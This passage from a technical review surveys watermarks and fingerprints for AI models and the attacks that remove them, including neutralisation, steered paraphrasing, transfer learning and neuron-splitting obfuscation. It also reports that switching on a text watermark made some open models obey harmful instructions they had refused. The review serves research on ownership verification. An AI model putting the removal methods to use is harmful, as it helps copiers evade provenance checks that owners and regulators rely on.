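| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | Top answer | 64.6% | 100% | 18.3% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Probabilities | 75.9% | 98.8% | 43.8% | 13.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Top answer | 67.0% | 74.7% | 25.2% | 4.7% |
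| CIFAR-100 | Probabilities | 31.4% | 100% | 1.5% | 27.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Top answer | 34.2% | 100% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The last three columns give the share of triggers that still worked in the copy. The entangled mark does far worse here than in its inventors' tests, probably because the thief's queries were different. When Yang and colleagues let the thief start from the owner's training pictures, the entangled mark scored 57% to 64% on Fashion-MNIST, close to the 58% that Jia and colleagues found. Entanglement seems to help mainly when the thief's queries resemble the owner's data.

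Some of DeepTracer's successes are weaker evidence than they appear. One CIFAR-10 copy, made with artificial images, gave the chosen label to 97% of the collages but classified only 16.7% of ordinary photos correctly, when guessing would get 10%. That copy is too inaccurate to be worth selling. And because all the collages share one label, a broken model could pass the test by giving that label to almost everything. The Fashion-MNIST copy with 87.2% accuracy is much better evidence, since a thief could use it.

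### Questions and answers for language models

A language model has no fixed list of classes, so its owner trains it to give chosen answers to secret questions. *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version in which a sentiment classifier outputs "Positive" when given a meaningless trigger string such as "cf".

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) wraps the secret input in a prompt written as an instruction. The owner trains the model on pairs of secret inputs and answers using an adapter, a small set of extra weights. According to the paper, the mark does not harm the model's general performance and persists even after extensive fine-tuning.

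*SIF* (Zhao, Lou and Zheng, 2026) reports much worse results for the same kind of mark in LLaVA-1.5, a model that handles images and text. The mark's success rate was 67% with the weights stored in 8 bits, 32% with 4 bits, and between 9% and 24% after further training on four different datasets. However, the researchers were promoting a rival method, and they applied the mark to a kind of model it wasn't designed for. Storing weights in 8 bits is also a small change, so the 67% rate suggests that the model never learned the mark properly. Still, an owner would need to test a trained-in pair on the model in question to know whether it survives fine-tuning.

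In these schemes the owner can pick any answer, so others may suspect that the owner picked it after seeing the suspect model's output. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) removes some of that freedom. As *EverTracer* explains, the owner writes questions, in natural language or as random strings, and a cryptographic hash function assigns each one its answer word. In a simple version, the owner could number a list of 1,000 words, hash each question and use the last three digits of the result to pick a word. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and the owner can't get a different word without changing the question. In tests on several language models, the mark still worked after fine-tuning.

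A random word is a strange answer to a sensible question, and the training has to push the model a long way to produce it. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) uses answers that are unlikely but still plausible, a method called Perinucleus sampling. The owner has a language model write a question and then looks at how likely the model to be marked is to begin its reply with each possible token. Suppose the question is what to plant in a shady garden, and the likeliest first words are:

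| Word | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| ferns | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| hostas | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| ivy | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| moss | 0.06 | 0.91 |
| mint | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| violets | 0.02 | 0.97 |

The owner sets a threshold, here 0.8, and adds up the probabilities down the list until the total reaches it at "ivy". The first three words are therefore the nucleus, the answers the model would normally give. The owner then picks a word at random from the next few, say "moss", "mint" and "violets". If the answer is longer than one token, the model completes it with the most likely continuation. Training then raises the probability of the chosen answer until the model reliably gives it. This should disturb the model less than teaching it to answer with an unrelated word, because "moss" was already a possible reply.

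Researchers disagree about how much trained-in pairs harm a model. Instructional Fingerprinting describes its pairs as harmless, while Zhao and colleagues say that such marks make a model less useful. Nasery and colleagues note that the risk grows with the number of pairs. This may explain part of the disagreement, since a few pairs can do almost no harm even if thousands of badly chosen ones do more.

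### Inputs found instead of trained in

An owner can also leave the model unchanged and search for an input that it already answers in an unusual way, which gives a fingerprint in the strict sense. In TRAP, a method by Gubri and colleagues, the owner asks for a random number and adds a short string of tokens to the request. A search program changes the string until the model reliably replies with a number chosen in advance, such as 314. The program uses the gradient with respect to the input to suggest which tokens to change, as attackers do when making adversarial examples. ProFLingo works similarly, but it puts the string before the question and looks for an answer that defies common sense.

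Such a search can't harm the model, because it changes no weights, and it still works after release. But the strings look like gibberish, and a string tuned to one exact set of weights may stop working when the weights change. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, ProFLingo's success rate on LLaVA-1.5 was 76% with 8-bit weights and 43% with 4-bit weights. Across six further-trained versions of the model, it ranged from 0% to 48%.

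Zhao and colleagues' own method, SIF, searches for small changes to an ordinary photo that make a model use certain words slightly more often when describing it. The description still makes sense, and the verifier checks for the bias. In their tests, SIF's success rate after further training was 31% to 67%, higher than ProFLingo's on every version, though at the lower end most of the tests still failed.

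Xiong and colleagues' more basic objection is that someone who did not train the model can run the same search, find their own strings and claim to be the owner. They think access through a public interface is enough for this, though it would be harder because the usual search needs gradients. If the model's weights are public, anyone can do it. A trained-in mark is better evidence, since only someone who has trained the model can put one in. But a thief with the weights could add a second mark, so the owner needs a dated commitment to show which mark came first.

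### Choosing the questions and the test

The number of pairs an owner needs depends partly on how much of the mark they expect to survive. Jia and colleagues calculate that if chance alone would produce the intended answer 10% of the time, 30 queries are enough for 95% confidence when the copy gives that answer more than 23% of the time. At 18.7%, the owner needs almost 100. (The section on proof of ownership covers how to calculate the odds of a chance match properly.) The owner also needs spare pairs, because any pair shown in one dispute may be useless in the next. But the model must memorise each additional pair, and a long series of test questions gives the thief more chances to notice them.

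Natural questions are harder to notice. Zhao and colleagues measured the perplexity of several kinds of query. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 75 means that the model's average uncertainty about each token was the same as in a choice among 75 equally likely tokens.

| Queries | Average perplexity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 76 | 10 | 805 |
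| SIF | 45 | 31 | 54 |
| ProFLingo | 1,261 | 1,028 | 1,611 |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 2,467 | 1,390 | 7,196 |

In this sample, a thief who refused every query with a perplexity above 900 would have blocked all the ProFLingo and Instructional Fingerprinting tests without turning away any ordinary users.

One advantage of unnatural questions is that no customer will ask them by accident. When the question is natural and the answer plausible, an unmarked model may well give the expected reply too. In the garden example, the unmarked model begins its answer with "moss" 6% of the time. Natural pairs are harder to detect, but an owner needs more of them to make a convincing case.

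The owner must also decide what counts as a match. Nasery and colleagues distinguish three rules. Take a pair whose answer is "moss and mint":

- Under the strictest rule, the reply must begin with those words.
- A looser rule accepts them anywhere, so "You could plant moss and mint" passes.
- The loosest accepts a keyword, so "Try some moss" passes too.

A strict matching rule protects innocent developers but fails if the thief's service opens every reply with a greeting. A loose rule tolerates such changes but produces more accidental matches. Xiong and colleagues go further and score the overall similarity between the reply and the expected text. They also train the model to reply in an error-correcting code, in case the thief alters part of the reply. Their method passed every test on 12 language models. But its queries come from a secret encoder that scrambles the text, so a perplexity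 filter would probably catch them unless the owner found a way to disguise them.

The owner needs to limit how far an input can differ from the trigger and still produce the secret answer. Image classifiers often respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger, and a thief can exploit this by reconstructing a rough version of the trigger and training the model to ignore it. *SEW* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much noise can be added to the trigger before the model is no longer sure of the secret answer. The more noise it takes, the more near misses would work for a thief. To reduce their number, *SEW* trains the model to give the secret label to pictures with the exact trigger and the true label to pictures with a slightly wrong one. The mark withstood six removal attacks, but an owner should check that it also works through the suspect's interface, because a service that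 shrinks or compresses uploaded pictures could turn the exact trigger into a near miss that the model has learned to ignore.

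## Identifying a copy trained on a model's outputs

A rival who trains a new model on another model's answers doesn't copy that model's weights and usually doesn't copy its trigger set. The owner can still put a faint statistical pattern into everything the original model writes, hoping the rival's model learns it along with the answers.

### A pattern in ordinary text

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the program that runs it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A text watermark changes how the program draws. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes KGW, an influential early scheme in which the program hashes the preceding few tokens together with a secret key. The hash determines which tokens in the vocabulary are favoured, so the favoured set changes with the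 preceding tokens. The program adds a fixed bonus to the score of every favoured token and then draws as usual.

A bonus of 3 multiplies a token's odds by about 20. Suppose that after "The soup was", the model gives "hot" a probability of 80% and "warm" 20%, and the key favours only "warm". The bonus raises "warm" to 83%. If the model instead gives one word a probability of 99.9%, the same bonus raises the alternative only from 0.1% to about 2%. Facts, sums and code therefore carry a weaker watermark than open-ended prose.

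The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It works out which tokens the key favoured at each position, counts how many of them the text contains, and compares the count with chance:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of words scored (real detectors count tokens), γ is the share of words expected to be favoured by chance, and G is the number of favoured words found. If γ is one quarter, an unmarked text of 200 words would contain about 50 favoured words, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the detector finds 90, z is 40/6.1, or about 6.5. Roughly one in 1.5 billion unmarked texts of this length would contain 90 or more. The usual bell-curve approximation gives one in 30 billion, so a verifier should use the exact binomial calculation for an accurate figure.

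Longer texts give much stronger evidence of a watermark. Unmarked texts reach 9 favoured words out of 20 in 4% of cases, but they reach 90 out of 200 far less often, although the proportion is the same.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini, replaces the bonus with a knockout tournament. The preceding tokens and the key produce several secret lists, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1 at random. With two lists, the program draws four candidates using the model's normal probabilities, say "hot", "warm", "hot" and "salty", and pairs them off. If the first list gives "warm" and "salty" a 1 and "hot" a 0, "warm" and "salty" win the first round. If the second list gives "salty" a 1 and "warm" a 0, the program writes "salty". The detector averages the 0s and 1s for all the tokens in a text. Marked text averages more than unmarked text, which should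 average about a half.

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) explains that, averaged over all possible keys, SynthID-Text's tournament picks each token exactly as often as the model would without the watermark. KGW's bonus shifts the probabilities. Hindustan Times' *Watermarking AI-generated text is getting easier* reports that Google compared user feedback on 20 million Gemini responses and found no appreciable difference between marked and unmarked ones. But an average can hide changes in individual answers. The Russian security magazine Xakep reports that Andrea Siposova of Lasso Security switched on SynthID-Text in six open models and found that some of them then obeyed harmful instructions they had previously refused, with the effect varying by key.

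### From a marked text to a trained model

A mark in a text shows that the marked model probably wrote or processed it, but doesn't show which. A press officer who uses Claude only to tidy or translate a statement may end up with a marked document, as Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out. Someone could also forge the mark. *DITTO* (2025) proposes doing this by training a model on marked text, isolating the pattern it has learned, and adding that pattern to another model's output.

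An owner who accuses a rival of copying has to show that the rival's model learned from marked text. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found that such a model comes to prefer the favoured words, an effect they call radioactivity. The preference is weak and appears only after word sequences from the model's training data, because each sequence has its own list of favoured words. The ordinary detector will therefore usually find nothing in a few of the suspect model's replies.

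In their main experiment, the researchers used Llama-2-chat-7B as the owner's model to generate 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. The watermark was KGW, set to favour a quarter of the vocabulary, selected according to the two preceding tokens. The researchers then trained an older model, Llama-1-7B, on six mixtures in which watermarked text made up between 0% and 100% of the total.

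If the verifier has the suspect model's weights, they feed it marked text and record the token it gives the highest probability at each position. Marked text contains the sequences where a learned preference would appear. If the verifier has only black-box access, they send prompts, collect the replies, and score only sequences that occur often in the owner's marked text. This took about 10,000 queries in the experiment.

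The test can detect a weak preference for favoured words because it scores so many tokens. Sander and colleagues scored 225,000 predictions for a model whose weights they had. With that many, a rate of 25.4% favoured words, compared with the 25% expected by chance, would be enough for a p-value below 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

| Does the owner know which texts the rival used? | Access to the suspect | Marked share of training text | p-value |
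|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | White-box | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Yes | Black-box | 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| No | White-box | 5% | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| No | White-box | 10% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| No | Black-box | 10% | About 10⁻⁵ |

A company can detect copying much more easily if it can identify the rival's accounts and has kept their conversations than if it has to guess what the rival collected. With 5% marked text and white-box access, the p-value was about 10⁻⁶ when only 1% of the owner's records had ended up in the rival's training data, and below 10⁻³⁰ when 10% had.

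The test can also flag an innocent model. A suspect that repeats a phrase from a marked prompt will repeat its favoured words too, even if it never trained on marked text. And if the same phrase appears a thousand times, one chance match is counted a thousand times. Sander and colleagues ran the black-box test on a model that had never seen marked text. When they scored each sequence only once, the average p-value was still below 10⁻³⁰, which would have wrongly identified the model as a copy. When they also ignored sequences already in the prompt, the average rose to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for an innocent model.

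*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes another way the test can fail. The calculation assumes that the owner applied the mark token by token. If the owner instead selected whole passages because they happened to contain many favoured words, a model that was not trained on those passages but writes in a similar style will predict the favoured words too often, and the test will wrongly flag it.

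A valid positive result doesn't prove that a developer knowingly trained on another model's text. Sander and colleagues mention that people hired to write training data have used ChatGPT to do the work, and marked text also spreads across the web. Unknowing use becomes less plausible as the share of marked text in the training data grows. However, the test measures how confident the verifier can be that marked text was present, and doesn't directly measure that share.

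### How much of the mark gets through

Students learn a watermark less well when its key uses more preceding tokens. A single token recurs often enough for the student to memorise what follows it, but most four-token sequences are rare. When Sander and colleagues trained entirely on marked text and scored 30,000 tokens of the student's output, the average p-value for KGW was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four. Using more tokens also makes it harder for outsiders to work out which tokens the watermark makes more likely, so an owner has to choose between secrecy and a mark that students learn.

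Two studies reached different results on whether a student model picks up the SynthID-Text watermark, but they tested for it under different conditions. Pan and colleagues trained Llama-7B on 200,000 watermarked questions and answers, then scored only the student's output on unrelated prompts. They found no significant trace in a million tokens when the key used two preceding tokens. The *TextSeal* study found a strong trace even when the key used three preceding tokens, but it had access to the student's weights and the exact texts the student had learned from.

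The test behind the earlier result was also poorly calibrated. Unmarked text should get a p-value of about 0.5 on average, but Pan and colleagues' test gave it 0.99 in this setting. The student trained on marked text got 0.58, which is too high to be evidence of a mark by the usual standard but well below 0.99. Some of the pattern may therefore have reached the student, and the test may have been too skewed to detect it.

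### Removing the mark before or after training

A rival who suspects a watermark can rewrite the collected answers before training on them. Pan and colleagues tried this with an ordinary paraphrasing model and with one they steered away from the words the watermark favours.

To steer it, they had to find out which words the owner's mark favoured without having the key. They trained a student on the marked text and compared its predictions before and after training. If training raised a word's probability after a certain phrase from 10% to 15%, they gave the word a score of 0.75 as a suspected favourite. Any word whose probability at least doubled got a score of 1. They did this only for common phrases, because students learn little about the mark from rare ones.

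The rival can also use the same scores to try to remove the mark after training. This attack, which Pan and colleagues call neutralisation, leaves the student's weights unchanged but lowers the score of each suspected favourite whenever the student generates text. The table gives the median p-values for the student's output. Small values mean the mark is still detectable.

| Mark | Preceding tokens | Tokens scored | No attack | Plain paraphrase | Steered paraphrase | Neutralisation |
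|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 0 | 3,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁸¹ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| KGW | 1 | 30,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| KGW | 2 | 1 million | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| SynthID-Text | 0 | 3,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SynthID-Text | 1 | 30,000 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| SynthID-Text | 2 | 1 million | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that steered paraphrasing and neutralisation both remove the watermark thoroughly. Their results support this for steered paraphrasing. Neutralisation of KGW looks less complete, because the p-value kept falling as the researchers scored more text. For the version of KGW that uses no preceding tokens, it fell from 0.08 at 1,000 tokens to 0.03 at 2,000 and 0.01 at 3,000. If that trend continued, 30,000 tokens would give a z-score of about 7, and a verifier with an ordinary account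 could easily collect that many.

Neutralisation is still the more worrying attack for an owner, because it takes few resources and the student did about as well on the benchmarks tested as one trained with no attack. Paraphrasing preserved less of what the student had learned.

Further training is a less targeted way to weaken the traces a watermark leaves in a copy. Sander and colleagues trained a student model on text that was 10% watermarked, then trained it again on conversations written by people. The average p-value, measured with white-box access, rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is weaker but still strong evidence that the student had learned from watermarked text.

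Some researchers have responded by moving the mark out of the choice of words. *Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026) puts it in the model's conversational behavior, which a paraphrase may leave intact. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) deals with a rival who collects no text and only uses the original model to grade the student's answers. A pattern in the grades shaped the form of the student's answers and how it solved problems. The mark was still detectable after further training, but targeted removal weakened it more.

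### Testing a student through its interface

A commercial rival may well keep the student's weights private, and the 2024 black-box test works poorly when the key uses several preceding tokens or the rival collects only a little text. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test based on the overall direction in which the suspect's text would push another model.

The verifier has the original model answer 512 prompts under its real key, then again under each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used with the public. A small, unmarked model serves as a probe. For each of the 1,000 collections of answers, the verifier computes the probe's average gradient with respect to its weights, which is the direction the weights would have to move to make that text more likely. The verifier does the same for the suspect's answers to a separate set of prompts.

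All these gradients look alike at first because all the texts are, say, solutions to maths problems. Chang and colleagues therefore remove the directions that 43 unrelated models have in common. They then measure how closely the remainder of the suspect's gradient points the same way as the remainder for each key, and rank the real key among the decoys:

p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well) / (number of decoys + 1)

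If four of the 999 decoy keys match at least as well as the real key, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The reasoning is the same as in the shuffling test for comparing weights, with decoy keys in place of shuffled models. But with 999 decoys, p can't go below 0.001, which is too high for a search through thousands of models.

Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 student models of 24 kinds, with up to 8.2 billion weights, on about 1,900 watermarked maths solutions each. At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the new test detected 79% of the students with the narrowest window, and the older test detected 29%. With the widest of the three windows, the new test detected 45% and the older one 1.3%. Most of the students the new test missed had also failed to learn the maths, so an owner has little reason to worry about them.

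The other results show where the test stops working. These figures are for the widest window and allow one false alarm in 100:

- When marked solutions made up 10% or less of the training text, the test did no better than chance. It caught more than 90% of students when the share was 75% or more.
- When the rival trained only a small adapter, the test caught 16%. With a large one it caught all of them.
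- When the verifier asked about the kind of maths that the student had learned from, the test caught 83%. With questions about code it caught 4%, so the verifier has to guess correctly what the rival was after.
- Storing the weights in 8 bits, deleting a tenth of them, or further training by trial and error with rewards made little difference to detection.
- Further training on unmarked reasoning text reduced detection to 1%, the same as chance.

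In the last case, a white-box test that used the original training texts still found the mark in 95% of the same students. Chang and colleagues report a similar result when the rival rewrites the solutions before training. So a rival can hide the inherited pattern from anyone who sees only the text, but a verifier who obtains the weights, perhaps through a court order, may still find it.

### Why open weights defeat these marks

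KGW and SynthID-Text apply their watermarks in the program that draws the tokens, not in the model's weights. An owner who publishes the weights also hands over that program. Anyone can delete the few lines that apply the watermark, or run the weights with software that lacks them, and the model will write unmarked text of the same quality.

An owner could instead train the model so that its own probabilities lean towards the favoured words. Sander and colleagues note that Gu and colleagues did this in 2023 by training a model to imitate the output of a marked one. The model then produces marked text even with ordinary software. The same thing happened by accident in Pan and colleagues' student models, whose output carried the pattern although nobody had marked it.

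However, a pattern trained into the weights can fade with further training, and people often fine-tune the open models they download. The results of Chang and colleagues suggest that a modest amount of fine-tuning can be enough to hide the pattern from a text detector. Someone with the weights could also apply neutralisation. For an open model, a mark of this kind may help to track careless reuse, but an owner shouldn't count on it against someone who wants to remove it.

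### Could a better mark survive?

*Watermarks in the Sand*, a 2023 paper by Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, argues that no mark in generated content can withstand every attacker who wants to preserve the content's quality. It assumes that the attacker can tell whether an answer is still good and can make small random changes that often leave it good.

The attacker then replaces a short stretch of the text, keeps the change if the answer is still good, and repeats this many times. If these small changes can eventually turn any good answer into any other, the text ends up as a more or less random good answer, unrelated to the one the model first gave. The detector can't flag it, because a detector that flagged most good answers would also flag text by innocent writers. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of how the mark works.

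The usual reply is that the steps take work, and distillation could require a lot of it, because a rival with 200,000 collected answers would have to run a long series of rewrites and checks on each one. The rival would also need a judge that can recognise a good answer, which it may lack, since distillation is most attractive to developers whose own models aren't that good yet. This defence is weakest in maths and programming, where a short program can often check an answer. Even there, the program would also have to check the reasoning, because the student model learns from that as well as from the answer.

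The theorem therefore rules out a mark that nobody can remove, but it does not establish how much effort removal takes. The results of Pan and colleagues suggest that removing current marks takes fairly little effort, and their neutralisation attack does not require rewriting the answers.

### Marks on commercial models

Commercial developers now mark text mainly because the law requires it. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, whose transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, requires companies that supply generative AI to ensure that people can recognise its output as artificial. Organisations that publish such output have separate duties to disclose it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Free Press Journal.

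Before the law, OpenAI had a commercial reason not to mark ChatGPT's text. Willison (2024) cites a survey in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users told OpenAI they would use ChatGPT less if it marked its text and a competitor didn't. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in an update to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* that it was extending its marking to text in the EU.

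Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company uses a version of SynthID-Text and applies it worldwide. The current list in its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* names 19 models, including some released before the deadline, and covers access through the programming interface and through cloud companies. This coverage matters because someone collecting millions of answers to train a copy is unlikely to type the questions into a chat window.

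The stated limits are largely those the theory predicts. Short passages contain too little text for a reliable count, and exact code and factual statements leave the model little choice of words. Translation or heavy editing can remove the mark, and Anthropic says a complete rewrite will. For six of the older models, the mark may also be unreliable if the customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, which a rival collecting training data could do with a single line of code.

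The mark identifies Claude as the source of a text, but not the customer who generated it. If Anthropic found the mark in a rival's model, it would still need account records to show how the text got there. Anthropic presents the mark as a way to check documents, and its detector is in private preview for regulators, researchers, journalists and certain other organisations. Testing whether a model has learned from marked text is a different procedure, which neither document describes.

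### The accusations of February 2026

In February 2026, three American developers complained publicly about distillation. Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI made similar allegations against DeepSeek in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in other languages.

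In Computer Weekly's account, none of the three companies offered an output mark as proof. Anthropic cited the volume, structure and focus of the prompts, some of which asked Claude to write out step by step the reasoning behind a finished answer. It also said it had traced accounts to specific researchers through request metadata. This is evidence about who collected the answers, but a mark could help to show whether a particular model then learned from them.

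Anthropic announced its text mark in August, six months later. Google was already using SynthID, but a test on a rival's finished model would have had to detect a trace that survived whatever the rival did to the answers before training on them. OpenAI's letter describes Chinese developers cleaning collected data on a large scale and mixing it with synthetic text, which could weaken a mark even unintentionally.

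A future accusation could be stronger if the developer identifies the rival's accounts, because it would then have a record of the answers they received. In tests by Sander and colleagues, such records made it possible to detect watermarked text that made up only 1% of the training data. If the suspect publishes its models' weights, as DeepSeek does, the developer could run the more sensitive white-box test without permission.

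## Testing whether a mark survives deliberate removal

An owner can test a mark's durability by trying to remove it from a copy of the model, then checking whether the copy still works well enough to be worth stealing. A mark's inventors usually run some version of this test, but they also choose the attacks. Many marks that looked durable in those tests did not hold up against attacks chosen by other people.

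### What counts as a removal

To succeed, an attacker has to make the mark unreadable, keep the model useful, and spend less than it would cost to train a new model. The owner should quantify each of these conditions before testing begins. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) did so for a large comparison of marks on image classifiers.

A mark is unreadable once its score falls to a level that unmarked models reach by chance. To find that level, the researchers tried 100 random keys on each of 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 classifiers and set the threshold so that an unmarked model would exceed it 5% of the time. For the abstract pictures of Adi and colleagues, the threshold was 15% of the triggers. For Blackmarks, which stores a message in the way a classifier reacts to adversarial examples, it was 62%, so recovering 60% of the message from a copy does not show that the mark survived. A 5% false-alarm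 rate is too high for accusing anyone of theft, and a stricter threshold would make removal easier, so these tests, if anything, overstate how well the marks survive.

Lukas and colleagues counted a stolen model as still useful if removing the mark lowered its accuracy by no more than five percentage points. Their CIFAR-10 classifiers were right 94.2% of the time, so a five-point loss would raise the error rate from 5.8% to 10.8%. Many customers would notice that, and an owner may want a tighter limit. Average accuracy can also hide damage. Some marks made a classifier stop recognizing an entire class, which lowers average accuracy by only about 0.1 points when there are 1,000 classes, so the owner should check each class separately.

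The researchers measured the time an attack took as a share of the time needed to train the model from scratch, and called the attack fast if that share was less than a quarter. An owner should also consider how much labelled data an attack needs, because a thief with enough to train their own model has little reason to steal one.

### From ordinary changes to adaptive ones

The first tests should cover fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation, which a copier might do without knowing about the mark. The owner makes each change stronger until either the mark or the model fails, and notes which fails first.

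Testing removal with only one fine-tuning setting can make a mark look more robust than it is. In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a marked CIFAR-100 classifier for 50 passes through the data. Every trigger still worked when the learning rate (the size of each training step) was 0.0001, but none worked when it was 0.001.

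The owner should then design attacks around the mark itself. The scheme of Uchida and colleagues, for example, reads its message from the average of a layer's filters, the small groups of weights that each respond to one visual pattern. Without needing the key, Lukas and colleagues moved every filter slightly against that average to weaken the message, then fine-tuned the model to restore its accuracy. Of the weight-changing attacks they tried, only this one removed the mark, and it worked on both of their image datasets.

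A thief may use the marked model's answers to train a new model and then discard the stolen weights, so the owner should also train a model this way and check it for the mark. A thief may not answer every query honestly, so if verification will go through an interface, the owner should test whether the mark can still be detected when questions and answers are filtered.

### Eleven marks, no survivor

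Until 2021, inventors mostly tested their own marks against a handful of attacks. Lukas and colleagues then collected 29 methods and ran eleven published schemes against a common set of attacks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has more than 1.2 million training photos. They assumed the thief knew which scheme the owner had used but not its settings, and they let both sides choose their best settings from a list.

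None of the eleven schemes survived every attack. On CIFAR-10, removing the watermark lowered the stolen model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by at most two points for ten of the schemes and by three for the entangled watermark of Jia and colleagues. The five-point allowance therefore made little difference to the result.

| Mark | How it works | An attack that removed it |
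|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | Abstract pictures with random labels | Blurring incoming pictures (CIFAR-10 only) |
| Jia and colleagues | Triggers tied to ordinary pictures | Transfer learning |
| Uchida and colleagues | A message in the weights | Moving the filters against their average |
| DeepSigns | A message in one layer's activity | Reordering the layer's units |
| Blackmarks | A message in reactions to adversarial examples | Training a new model on adversarial examples |
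| DAWN | Wrong answers to a small share of queries | Querying several versions of each picture and averaging the answers |

Transfer learning was the most effective attack overall. The thief takes a free model trained on other pictures and trains it further on the marked model's outputs. The new model's basic feature detectors come from the free model, which may explain why it loses even the entangled watermark, the only mark that withstood every change to the weights on ImageNet. Lukas and colleagues conclude that transfer learning alone removes every mark on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, removing all eleven marks also required label smoothing, which softens the outputs so that no class gets full confidence.

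Transfer learning on ImageNet took 23 hours on one processor and cost about $10 at cloud prices, compared with 100 hours and $43 for training from scratch. That $33 difference is too small to motivate theft. The main saving is in labels, which the marked model supplies for free. The thief still needs suitable pictures, about 5,000 for CIFAR-10 and at least 500,000 for ImageNet.

Qiu and colleagues, whose *SEW* watermark responds only to its exact trigger, didn't test attacks that train a new model. They argue that a thief with enough data for such an attack would probably develop a model independently. This is reasonable for ImageNet but less so for CIFAR-10, where 5,000 unlabelled pictures were enough. The six attacks that *SEW* withstood all change an existing model's weights, so the results don't cover the kind of attack that did best in the earlier study.

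These findings apply most directly to image classifiers. A thief who wanted to replace a large language model in the same way would need to start from a free model of nearly the same quality. For language models, attacks that keep the stolen weights are a more obvious threat.

### The same answers from a different network

A thief can make a mark in the weights unreadable without reducing the model's accuracy, training anything or knowing which mark the owner used. Yan, Pan and colleagues did this in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023) by adding neurons that have no overall effect on the model's answers.

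Suppose a neuron passes its signal to the next layer with a weight of 0.8. A thief can replace it with two neurons that produce that same signal and have outgoing weights of 0.5 and 0.3, because their contributions add up to 0.8 times the signal. The thief can also add a pair with outgoing weights of 2 and −2, which cancel out, and then rescale the new neurons and shuffle them among the old ones to make them hard to spot.

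Adding neurons to a layer defeats a verifier who expects each weight in a fixed place. For example, the key in Uchida and colleagues' scheme no longer fits the enlarged layer. Yan and colleagues found that for most of the nine schemes they examined, the verification procedure couldn't run on the altered network. They then tried a simple repair, deleting the neurons with the smallest weights until the layer was the right size, but the marks were still unreadable. In most cases, the attack had added fewer than 5% extra neurons. A classifier carrying Uchida and colleagues' mark scored 91.55% both before and after the attack.

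The researchers also developed a way to find and delete the extra neurons, but it recovered the mark only when the verifier had the original marked model. An owner would normally keep that model, but an independent examiner would need the owner to hand it over.

In *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that the original structure can be recovered without it. Their method, CANON, relies on the thief having to keep the model's answers the same. The extra neurons must therefore cancel out, or add up to the old signal, everywhere the network uses them. CANON runs test inputs through the network and looks for neurons that are silent or always respond in proportion to one another. In the example above, it would merge the two substitutes and add 0.5 and 0.3 to get back to 0.8. It then adjusts every later layer that receives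 the signal.

Jiang and colleagues report that they recovered the structure in every test, even when the attacker combined several kinds of extra neuron. All the marks they evaluated became readable again, so the attack had hidden them without erasing them. However, the tests used convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. CANON doesn't carry its changes across attention or layer normalisation, two standard parts of language models, so the result doesn't show that it can repair a language model. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the thief leaves the model's function unchanged. A short round of fine-tuning after the attack could alter the exact proportions that CANON relies on, so an owner should test the attack and fine-tuning together.

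A trigger set avoids the problem. The altered network gives the same answer as the original to every input, including the secret ones, so all the triggers still work. This is a good reason to use both kinds of mark, as some of the nine schemes already do.

### A thief who runs the service

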